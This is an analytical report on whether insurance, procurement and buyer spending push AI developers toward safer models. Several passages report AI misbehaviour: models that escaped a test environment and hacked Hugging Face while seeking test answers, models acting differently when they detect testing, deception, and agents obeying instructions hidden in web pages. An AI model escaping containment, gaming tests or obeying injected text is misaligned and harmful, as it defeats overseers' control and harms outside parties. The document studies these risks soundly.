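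Allen reports that more than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. A filing allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an unproven allegation. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

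Allen cites an analysis published by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that compared 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance and found about 80% of the combinations excluded. This figure makes the gap in cover look larger than it is, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk, just as a homeowner doesn't need car insurance to cover house fires.

Exclusions could increase demand for safer models, because an uninsured organisation bears the full cost of a leak, but only if the organisation knows it is uninsured. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says most companies have not bought AI-specific policies and many have lost the AI cover they had. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so it benefits from concern about these gaps.

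Allen reports that in a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for explicit cover of generative AI. For a company that spends $200,000 a year on insurance, that is at least $20,000 more a year. None of that money would go to the developer of a safer model unless the insurer gave the company a reason to choose one.

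### Whether insurers price by model

No insurer appears to have announced lower prices for customers who choose one developer's general-purpose model over another's. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes standard technology policies priced on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, with no evaluation of how the model behaves. *When AI goes off-script*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, lists questions for insurers to ask about access controls, AI policies and unapproved tools, and a customer could improve its answers to all of them without changing its model.

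Some specialist insurers tie their cover more closely to how an AI system performs. Munich Re agrees a target accuracy or error rate for a particular system and pays out if the system falls short. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, requires customers to meet a safety and reliability standard called AIUC-1, with quarterly tests by third parties. These requirements apply to the whole system, so either a safer model or a better filter could help a customer meet them. Allen notes that AXA XL's AI cover is for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, which leaves out ordinary users of services such as ChatGPT.

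To price policies by model, insurers would need to know how often each model causes losses. But companies that only use AI barely appear in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). Test results could fill the gap, but common benchmarks measure what a model can do rather than how it fails, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in a report covered by *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026). Developers also restrict access to some of their most capable models, which makes independent testing harder. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re fears that insurers will treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. Insurers might then give a small developer no credit for building a safer model.

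*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers base prices on test scores and safeguards, and that they exclude risks they cannot yet bear, such as losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. An insurer that did both would have no financial reason to reward a model for avoiding the excluded failures.

### Risks that remain

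Insurers fear those failures because one faulty model can harm thousands of customers at once. Over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that this concentration is the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover.

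Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will very rarely face more than 130. If they all come from one shared fault, it can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion of claims in the remaining year. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but premiums of $150 million a year would comfortably cover the independent losses and fall far short in a $10 billion year.

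Filters stop only what they can detect. A filter may catch an agent that pastes a customer list into an email, but miss one that writes insecure code while appearing to do good work. Controls at one organisation also do little to protect outsiders from other users of the same model. A criminal who cannot get past one company's filter can try the same model through another account.

Some harm doesn't involve a customer. Allen reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while looking for the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety guardrails for the test. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI's customers could not have prevented the break-in by buying protection for their own use of AI.

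Insurance can compensate victims of a catastrophe only if someone has enough money to pay. For risks such as losing control of an AI system, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a mutual insurance fund for developers, catastrophe bonds or government support. In a mutual fund, each developer would help pay for the others' failures, which would give careful developers a reason to press careless ones to improve.

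### Tests that could reach developers

Companies that sell protection may still influence developers through the tests they create. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, and US car insurers later funded crash-test ratings that influenced vehicle design. AIUC-1 could have a similar effect. If an agent fails an AIUC-1 test because the model obeys instructions hidden in a web page, the agent's maker can report that specific fault to the model's developer, which is more useful to the developer than a survey showing that customers are worried.

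Writing for Armilla, which sells AI insurance, Dawson and Wahl (2026) argue in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that underwriting based on evidence about AI systems can turn safety into a financial incentive. At least one AI developer's co-founder has invested in the idea. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that Ben Mann of Anthropic was an early investor in AIUC.

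Governments could make such tests harder for developers to ignore. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets it license up to five independent organisations to verify AI systems, starting in July 2027. A draft federal bill would require large developers to use a licensed verifier every six months, whether or not customers wanted safer models. Allen supports this approach, but Fathom, the non-profit that developed it, funded his paper.

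Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Allen cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while enforcing security requirements inconsistently. AI insurers could do the same, and customers could meet even strict requirements by adding filters to a poor model. A certifier could measure the model's own contribution to safety by testing the same agent with the same filters on two different models. If insurers based their prices on the difference, customers would have a financial reason to choose the safer model.

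## Who chooses the model and what they can check

A test result or certificate can influence a sale only if someone with a say in the purchase understands it. The third and fourth premises of the market-pressure argument are that discontented practitioners have a say in the purchase and that they can tell which model is safer.

### Who has the final say

Someone other than the head of technology usually makes the final decision on AI. The research firm Verdantix interviewed 306 senior leaders responsible for AI strategy. *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026) reports that the chief executive decides on major AI investments at 40% of organisations, and the CIO or head of IT at 23%. Almost half of the organisations had a chief AI officer, but only 4% let that officer make the final decision. The Logicalis respondents with the final say on implementing AI may only have decided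 how to introduce systems that their chief executives had chosen to buy.

*Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives conducted between January and April 2026. Two-thirds were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control. This problem is partly older than AI, since no CIO fully controls software that another company runs. IBM also sells products for controlling AI, so it has an interest in this finding. Over two-thirds also said business units bypassed IT to adopt AI. This matters more for the third premise, because a CIO can't influence a purchase she doesn't know about. The organisations had average revenue of $14.4 billion, so this happens even at the large customers that developers most want to keep.

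These executives do have reasons to care. Their organisations had an average of 54 incidents involving AI agents in the previous year, counting any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. About nine of these incidents (17%) took more than four hours to contain (Davison, 2026, *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales*).

A CIO who leads a technology purchase may not stay in charge until the end. Gartner found unhealthy conflict in 68% of teams buying technology, and 49% of the purchases with such conflict changed leaders partway through. Purchases led by a CIO were 2.2 times as likely to end in a high-quality deal as those led by a chief executive, so technical knowledge may help when the person who has it also has authority.

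Daily users have less influence. GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026), a guide for US public bodies buying cloud products, recommends involving an AI lead, the heads of security and privacy, lawyers, procurement staff and the manager closest to the system. It does not list the analysts or caseworkers who will use the product all day, much as physicians often had little say over hospital software. The manager may raise these users' concerns, but only if they have reported what is wrong.

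### One purchase from request to renewal

Suppose the housing department of a US city wants an AI assistant to read applications for support and draft decisions.

**Request.** The head of the department asks for the assistant and will pay for it from her budget, but the finance office can refuse. Discussion at this stage is mostly about what the assistant needs to do. A finance specialist at a small city, quoted in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), said they did not care about the programming, only "how does it solve the problem?"

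The heads of security and privacy can each stop the purchase. They use a questionnaire to ask the vendor who supplies the model, where it runs and what happens to the city's data. The vendor's staff write the answers, and the vendor recovers the cost through its prices. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes an AI questionnaire with 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review (2026). At ten minutes per question, it would take more than 50 hours to complete.

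**Legal review.** The city's own lawyers can reject the vendor's terms. They ask whether the developer had the right to use its training data, and who pays if someone sues. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document without official status, would have the supplier cover outsiders' claims over intellectual property, data protection or equivalent rights. A tenant wrongly refused support might have a different kind of claim, which the city would have to pay itself.

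During the trial, caseworkers try the assistant on old applications, and the city pays for their time. They can report poor results, but the head of the department decides whether to continue. Under the European clauses, the supplier must test the system against measures and thresholds agreed beforehand, in the buyer's environment if asked.

A trial is good at finding common faults. With 500 applications, the city has a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects one application in 100, but only a 5% chance of seeing one that affects one in 10,000. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a longer trial won't help.

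Procurement staff can refuse to sign a contract, and a large one may need the approval of the city's chief executive or council. The city pays the agreed price and the cost of enforcing the terms. For example, the European clauses let the buyer audit the supplier once a year, but the buyer pays the auditor. It also pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's own costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke the terms. A city short of money may therefore never audit its supplier.

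**Renewal.** The head of the department can let the contract lapse, but the city would then have to pay to move its work elsewhere. The model may also have changed by then. IBM's study puts the average useful life of an AI model at about 14 months, so a two-year contract will often outlast the model that the caseworkers tried. GovRAMP suggests asking how much notice the supplier gives of a new model and whether the customer can stay on the old one. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) reports similar advice from technology leaders, but the city would have to pay for another trial to retest the model.

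Several people can stop this purchase, but a veto only enforces a minimum standard. If two products both satisfy the head of security, she has no further say, and the department will probably take the one that is cheaper or works better. To get the city to pay more for the safer one, she would have to persuade the people who control the budget and show them evidence that it was safer.

### What buyers ask about the model

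Two short public-sector documents show what buyers look for: the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form that state and local governments ask vendors to complete, and GovRAMP's guide. Each has 22 questions if follow-up questions aren't counted separately, although Kuehnert and colleagues count 23 in the FactSheet. The questions divide by main subject as follows.

| Subject | GovAI Coalition | GovRAMP |
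|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 1 | 7 |
| Security, access and permissions | 0 | 7 |
| Reliability, including updates and errors | 9 | 3 |
| Legal exposure, including discrimination | 6 | 1 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0 |
| General description and documents | 6 | 4 |

Some of the 44 questions could go in a different row, but none is about whether the model deceives people, pursues unintended goals or behaves differently when unobserved. A candid vendor could still mention such behaviour when asked about known risks. Two of GovRAMP's questions, on what the AI can do and whether a person must confirm important actions, would help a buyer limit the damage from a badly aligned agent.

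Auditors following the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) check that developers test for "excessive or malicious agency", meaning a model that does more than it should or acts harmfully. The EU model clauses for AI procurement require a way for people to halt the system safely and a description of what it was designed to optimise for, but they leave the supplier to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and the buyer to specify the required accuracy. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the clauses for setting no substantive requirements of their own on how suppliers develop AI.

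US federal agencies have had to include terms on model behaviour in new contracts since December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires them to establish that language models are truthful and politically neutral. At a minimum, agencies must request four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a card describing the model, the system or its data
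- guidance for users
- a way for users to report biased or untruthful output.

Agencies may also ask for scores on honesty and accuracy. Vought's definition of truthfulness includes admitting uncertainty, so it overlaps with alignment. But a model could answer factual questions honestly and still take actions its user would forbid.

Vendors don't always give useful answers when asked about their systems. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public officials. Twenty-one of the FactSheets gave no performance results, including 18 that named a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Another vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Twenty-two FactSheets got the lowest of three scores for disclosure about training data.

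Vendors had reasons to be vague. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, so vendors treated them partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Many vendors also build on other companies' models and may not know the answers. The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete, not that they are accurate. Officials often relied instead on certificates for security and general management, which gave them little information about how the model behaved.

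### Akerlof's market for lemons

In a 1970 paper about used cars, the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one will offer a price based on average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they stop selling. Average quality then falls, and buyers offer even less.

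The same can happen to safer models. In the earlier example, the safer of two models cost $100,000 a year more than the other and saved the buyer $120,000 in expected losses from data leaks. Suppose each model's price barely covers its developer's costs, and a buyer who could tell the models apart would pay slightly more than that price for either one.

| | Less safe model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
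| Lowest price the developer can accept | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Most an informed buyer would pay | $1,020,000 | $1,140,000 |
| Most an uninformed buyer would pay if half of all models are safer | $1,080,000 | $1,080,000 |

An informed buyer gains more from the safer model, and its developer can sell it at a profit. An uninformed buyer would pay at most $1.08 million for either model, $20,000 less than the safer one costs, so its developer must cut safety work or leave the market. Once buyers realise that only less safe models remain, they will pay no more than $1.02 million. Uninformed buyers would pay enough to cover the safer model's cost only if at least two-thirds of the models on sale were the safer kind, which would raise the average value to $1.1 million.

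The problem is milder for some AI risks than for used cars, because customers use a model every day and renew their contracts. A developer whose models often leak data will therefore get a bad reputation. But reputation does little to prevent failures that are rare, hidden or blamed on the software vendor.

The problem may be worse for alignment than for Akerlof's used cars, because his sellers know which cars are bad, while a developer may not know whether its own model would deceive people when the stakes were high. If the developer doesn't know, buyers would have to guess even if it were completely honest with them, and no one could sell a model proven to be safer until someone invented a better test.

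### Certificates, system cards and outside evaluators

A test helps buyers only if safer models pass it much more often than less safe ones. Suppose half of all models are safer, and 90% of those pass. If 30% of the less safe models also pass, then 75% of the models that pass are safer. A buyer would pay up to $1.11 million for a model that passes, enough to keep the safer developer in business. If 60% of the less safe models pass, the safer share falls to 60% and the price to $1.092 million, which is too low.

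GovRAMP suggests requesting a certificate for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but it is probably too easy for less safe developers to obtain one for it to serve this purpose. The standard, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and possible effects on people and society, and check and improve its processes. The effects on society include third-party risk, which most questionnaires leave out. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and no model has to reach a particular score. Two developers can both hold the certificate even if one trains much safer models, and a software vendor can hold it without having trained a model.

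System cards are more informative. A system card is a developer's report on a model's training, known risks and test results. Leading developers' cards often include tests for deception and for changes in behaviour when a model detects that it may be being tested. These cards are the main way buyers get evidence on alignment in an ordinary purchase, because GovRAMP recommends asking for a model card and federal agencies must request a card of some kind.

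But developers choose the tests and write the cards. If one developer reports deception in 2% of its tests and another reports 5% in different tests, a buyer can't tell which model is more honest. Cards can also be long and technical, and officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed disclosures. An agency can still satisfy the federal rule by filing a card without reading it.

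Outside evaluators could make these reports more credible. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

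These evaluators can see things that a customer's trial wouldn't reveal, such as how a developer monitors its unreleased models. METR will also work inside both companies, which could eventually let buyers compare them, but for now the evaluators' access and scope differ. Both developers chose to let the evaluators in. Unlike a bank, which must accept its examiners, a developer with something to hide can refuse to host any.

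The purchasing documents don't yet use such work. GovRAMP published its guide before either announcement, and its list of documents to request doesn't include an outside evaluation of the model. The FactSheet includes a question about independent studies, but only of bias, accuracy and unequal effects on different groups. Adding a question about deception would take little effort. A city's head of security would still need someone to explain the answer, and a summary rating several models on the same tests would help her more than a technical report on one.

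### What large customers have obtained

Most customers may not need to check models themselves. If developers sell the same model to everyone, a few expert customers can protect the rest. Suppose a developer earns $500,000 a year in profit from each of 1,000 large customers and could save $30 million a year by skipping some safety work. If 100 customers would notice and leave, the developer would lose $50 million a year in profit from them, so it does the work and all 1,000 benefit. Skipping the work raises profit only if fewer than 60 customers, or 6% of the total, would leave.

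This is the best reply to the lemons argument, and it doesn't require the typical CIO to be able to judge a model. It does require the experts to care about alignment and to get changes made to the model everyone uses. Other customers gain nothing if the developer gives the experts a special version or a private contract term instead.

Smaller customers can gain similar power by combining. Vendors hesitated to answer when San José asked about privacy and their use of data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The city found that other agencies had the same problem, and about 50 of them met in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that by March 2024 the group had more than 150 members and had released standard contract clauses and the FactSheet. The coalition now has over 600 members, and vendors that want to sell to them generally have to complete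 the FactSheet. Hundreds of vendors have used it, which San José could not have achieved alone. The weak answers limit this success, but some officials used them to start a longer conversation. One said that a vendor gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship".

The US government has tried to get more. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, proposed a contract clause that would have overridden sellers' own terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). After strong objections from industry, the GSA published a new draft in June that focused on protecting data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the revision protected trade secrets, capped one kind of liability and gave contractors a chance to correct faults before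 losing a contract.

Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still objected to parts of the new draft, such as the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued the clause around 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*) with some of the changes that industry groups had requested, so even the GSA, one of the world's largest customers, had to bargain.

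Contract terms written for governments can spread to other buyers. An article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the European clauses as a fast-growing source of good practice for private contracts. A company that copied them would gain audit rights and better records, but the clauses don't address deception or hidden goals.

Large customers have therefore obtained documents, data safeguards and some influence over what models say, but little that concerns alignment. The federal neutrality rule shows that a powerful buyer can make demands about a model's behaviour and end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct it. Such a buyer may also use its power for aims other than safety, as the rule shows.

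In the same federal policy, Vought notes that agencies may use vendors' disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, as long as they list the relevant criteria when they invite offers. An agency could announce that a tenth of each bidder's score will depend on independent tests for deception and unauthorised actions. Developers would then have a reason to submit to comparable tests, and a city with no experts of its own could read the results.

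## What buyers say they want and what they pay for

The fifth premise of the market-pressure argument is that buyers who can tell which model is safer will give up money, capability or convenience to have it, but they may not be willing to. Venture capital firms have asked organisations why they change models, and payment data show which developers those organisations go on to pay. However, the surveys combine safety with security or compliance, and the payment data don't include the reasons for buyers' choices.

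### Why organisations say they change models

The survey result that looks best for the market-pressure argument comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which reported in 2024 why organisations switched language models. Security and safety came first at 46%, ahead of price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%), according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. Respondents could evidently give several reasons, since the figures add up to 173%.

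Menlo's next survey appears to show much weaker demand for safer AI. heise's *Changing of the guard* reports that in mid-2025, 61% gave performance as a reason for changing supplier, 36% gave price and 22% gave security and compliance.

The two surveys probably asked different kinds of people, so they don't establish that buyers lost interest in safety within a year. The 2024 report was about enterprises. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers who were building AI applications, some at companies with at least 5,000 employees and others at start-ups. If, for example, 46% of enterprises and 10% of start-ups named security in both years, a sample with two start-ups for every enterprise would give 22% without anyone having changed their mind.

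The answer categories also changed between 2024 and 2025. A company worried that a model might deceive its customers could tick "security and safety" in 2024, but might not count that worry as "security and compliance" in 2025. Performance and expanded capabilities were separate answers in 2024, and between 42% and 83% of respondents could have given at least one of them. The 61% who named performance in 2025 is in the middle of that range, so interest in better models may not have grown.

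The 22% may also represent very few people. Only 11% of Menlo's respondents had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had done neither. If only those who had changed supplier gave reasons, the 22% is about four people. If those who had upgraded also gave reasons, it is about 25. In the first case, about 2% of the sample had left a supplier over security or compliance, too few for most developers to notice.

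Menlo has invested in Anthropic and would gain from evidence that buyers will pay for safer AI. Its 2025 result is more believable because it goes against that interest. Even in the 2024 passage that put security and safety first, Menlo wrote that some enterprises had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Claude became the most capable model.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed executives at 100 of the world's largest companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report that CIOs who adopted Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis consistently cited rapid gains in capability. Over a third of companies preferred closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, to open-weight models, which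 anyone can download and run. Data security was one of the reasons, which surprised the firm, perhaps because a company can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending its data to anyone.

When an established software supplier offered an AI product, 65% of the companies preferred it to a newer firm's, citing trust, easy integration and simple purchasing. About 80% were comfortable with a model's developer hosting it for them, up from about 40% in March 2024. But a company can trust OpenAI with its files without having a view on whether OpenAI's models behave well when unmonitored.

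### What the spending figures measure

Spending is a better guide than survey answers to what buyers will give up, but figures for the same market can give very different impressions. Menlo Ventures (2026) estimates that in a year Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending rose from 40% to 55%, OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

Ramp sells software for managing company spending, so it can see what its customers buy. Its AI Index measures how many of them pay for AI, not how much they spend. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 56.8% paid for AI in October 2026. Anthropic was paid by 44.8% of businesses, OpenAI by 40.6%, and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, by only 6.3%. SpaceXAI's share grew fastest, by 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian attributes this growth to its coding product and a popular agent, and does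 not mention safety.

| Source | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, November 2026 | Share of enterprises' API spending | 55% | 31% | How many businesses chose each developer |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Share of Ramp's business customers making any payment | 44.8% | 40.6% | How much each business spent |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Share of 100 large companies using the developer's models in daily work | 44% | 78% | Start-ups, and how heavily each company used the models |

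OpenAI's large lead in the a16z survey may partly reflect who answered. Large companies adopted OpenAI's models early for chatbots and customer support, and the survey excluded the coding start-ups that buy heavily from Anthropic. Each investor's survey favors the company that the investor owns a stake in, but a16z also cites a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, in which about 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic.

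Ramp's customers are not typical either. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment during the month, however small (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). In a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey for a period ending in early May, only 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the two weeks before they answered. The index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

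The index does show that many businesses pay both developers. The shares of businesses paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is about half of the businesses that paid for AI. A business that started paying Anthropic over safety worries may well have kept paying OpenAI too.

Developers have much more reason to please some of these businesses than others. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The typical business in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, 625 times as much as the typical business overall. These heavy spenders are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. A worried CIO at a furniture maker may be typical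 of respondents to the regret surveys, but her company contributes little to a developer's revenue.

Growth in other departments' spending may not increase demand for safer models. Customer service rose from 0.8% of the assigned spending in June to 13.3% in October. Many companies in Sinch's survey had withdrawn customer-facing agents, often after leaks of customer data, so these departments have good reason to want safer models, but Kharazian expects them to favour cheap, fast ones.

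### How much price matters

Buyers who refused to pay a little more for any improvement would be unlikely to pay more for safety. The best evidence on price comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of models and pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word.

Studies of OpenRouter differ widely on how much price affects use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) compared models across 100 trillion tokens of use and found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. They concluded that demand was relatively insensitive to price. But better models usually cost more, so high prices and heavy use can go together even when every customer would like to pay less.

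*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by comparing prices for the same model. Several companies often host one open-weight model at different prices, which change from day to day. When a host's price was 1% lower, its customers used about 1.1% more tokens. Some of this sensitivity comes from OpenRouter's own software, which can send requests to cheaper hosts automatically.

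The developer of a safer model would probably lose fewer customers than this if it raised its price, because its customers could not buy an identical model elsewhere. Neither study can show how many would stay because of safety. The first study's figure is too low to use as a measure of price sensitivity, and the second study applies only to companies selling the same product.

Buyers do pay more for something other than scores on tests of ability. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same scores. Even so, open-weight models' share of tokens was about 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. Menlo's 2026 figures suggest a similar price gap. Open-weight models had 19% of usage but only 4% of spending, so buyers spent less than a fifth as much per unit of use on them as on closed models.

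Safety could explain part of this very large premium, but the researchers suggest that the tests may miss differences in ability, or that customers may worry about open-weight models' reputation, privacy or technical support. A company that pays ten times as much for a closed model may care a great deal about safety, or it may just want technical support.

Spending on sensitive work might help separate these reasons, since a mistake in a contract usually matters more than one in a list of search keywords. Aubakirova and colleagues found that OpenRouter users paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work and $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results). Legal work went to cheap models, but finance and health work went to expensive ones. They think users in those two fields are paying for accuracy, reliability and specialist knowledge.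 The pattern is too mixed to show that buyers choose safer models when more is at stake.

### Using several models at once

An organisation that already uses several models can respond to a safety worry by moving work between them, without changing supplier. A bank could keep a cheap model for summarising meetings and move its loan decisions to a safer one. The safer model's developer would gain revenue, but a survey of supplier changes would not detect the shift.

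The number of organisations in this position depends on what researchers count. In the a16z survey, 81% of companies used at least three model families in testing or daily work, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of companies using models through Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, used a single model in any given month. Among the rest, most sent over 90% of their work to one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found a similar pattern among individual applications on OpenRouter, where only 35.8% used two or more models in the latest month of its data.

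These results are compatible. If the bank runs 30 applications, ten on each of three models, it counts as a company that uses three models, even though each application uses only one. Azure also sold mostly OpenAI's models at the time, so a company that used Claude elsewhere would have seemed to rely on one model more than it did.

Using several models makes it easier for a company to move work to a safer model or a cheaper one. The bank's finance department could use the same arrangement to move loan decisions to the cheapest model that did them well enough. To see which kind of move is more common, researchers would need records of which tasks companies moved and the price, ability and safety of the old and new models. The public OpenRouter data do not include measures of safety.

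### American companies and Chinese models

US companies considering Chinese open-weight models had to weigh a security warning against a low price. In 2025, Menlo found that enterprises were reluctant to use APIs from Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had only 1% of enterprise use. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13% over the year, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Over half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States, so American adoption could be higher or lower than these figures.

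By November 2026, American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models had become a political issue. The Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on it, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

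A company can reject a Chinese API and use a Chinese open-weight model without contradicting itself, so this is not clearly a victory for price over safety. Using the API sends the company's data to the developer, but the company can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep its data there, which removes one of the largest risks to the buyer. The model may still have faults that the developer trained into it, deliberately or not, and those are much harder to find.

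A model's country of origin is also a poor measure of its safety. Companies that ignored the chairs' concerns may have tested the models and found them as safe as American ones, or they may not have checked. The chairs do not seem to expect customers to solve the problem. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models so that companies have another cheap choice.

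### Why Anthropic gained business customers

Anthropic's growth is the most important evidence from buyers' actual spending, because the company is known for its safety work and now takes more than half of enterprise API spending. VentureBeat, a technology news site, argues that the two are connected. It says businesses need a model that behaves consistently from one version to the next, because thousands of employees may depend on the same instructions. Anthropic's safety research helps provide this, since the methods that detect deception or flattery in a model can also detect erratic behaviour.

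VentureBeat found customers who support this account. The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, which gave Claude to 2,500 developers, said that Anthropic stressed safety and security more than its rivals and discussed security at every meeting. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, compared models and singled out Claude for limiting "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". GitLab's remark is unusually good evidence for the market-pressure argument because it describes a buyer who compared how models behaved and preferred the better-behaved one.

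The rest of the article's evidence is weaker. Its market share figures come from Menlo, and it does not mention that Menlo has invested in Anthropic. It quotes Simon Smith of the marketing agency Klick Health at length, but he preferred Claude's writing style and thought OpenAI's best models were probably the smartest for research and reasoning. Palo Alto Networks also said it was developing new features 20% to 30% faster with Claude, which would have been reason enough to buy it. The article counts Anthropic's longer system card (153 pages to OpenAI's 60) as an advantage to buyers, but a long report can describe an unsafe model.

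The rival explanation is that Claude was better at writing code. Menlo dates Anthropic's rise from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and attributes it to demand for code generation, a training method that works well for tasks with checkable answers, and training models to use tools. By mid-2025, Claude had 42% of the code generation market, compared with OpenAI's 21%. The a16z survey also found that coding explained a large part of Anthropic's gains, so investors in rival companies agree on the cause. Menlo summed up its 2026 findings with the words "For now, money follows capability", although it could have promoted safety as a selling point for Anthropic.

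Coding alone could produce a market share as large as Anthropic's. Suppose engineering accounts for 72% of API spending, which is its share of the spending that Ramp can assign to departments. If Anthropic had 65% of engineering spending and 30% of the rest, its overall share would be 55%, even without any special appeal to lawyers, hospitals or banks.

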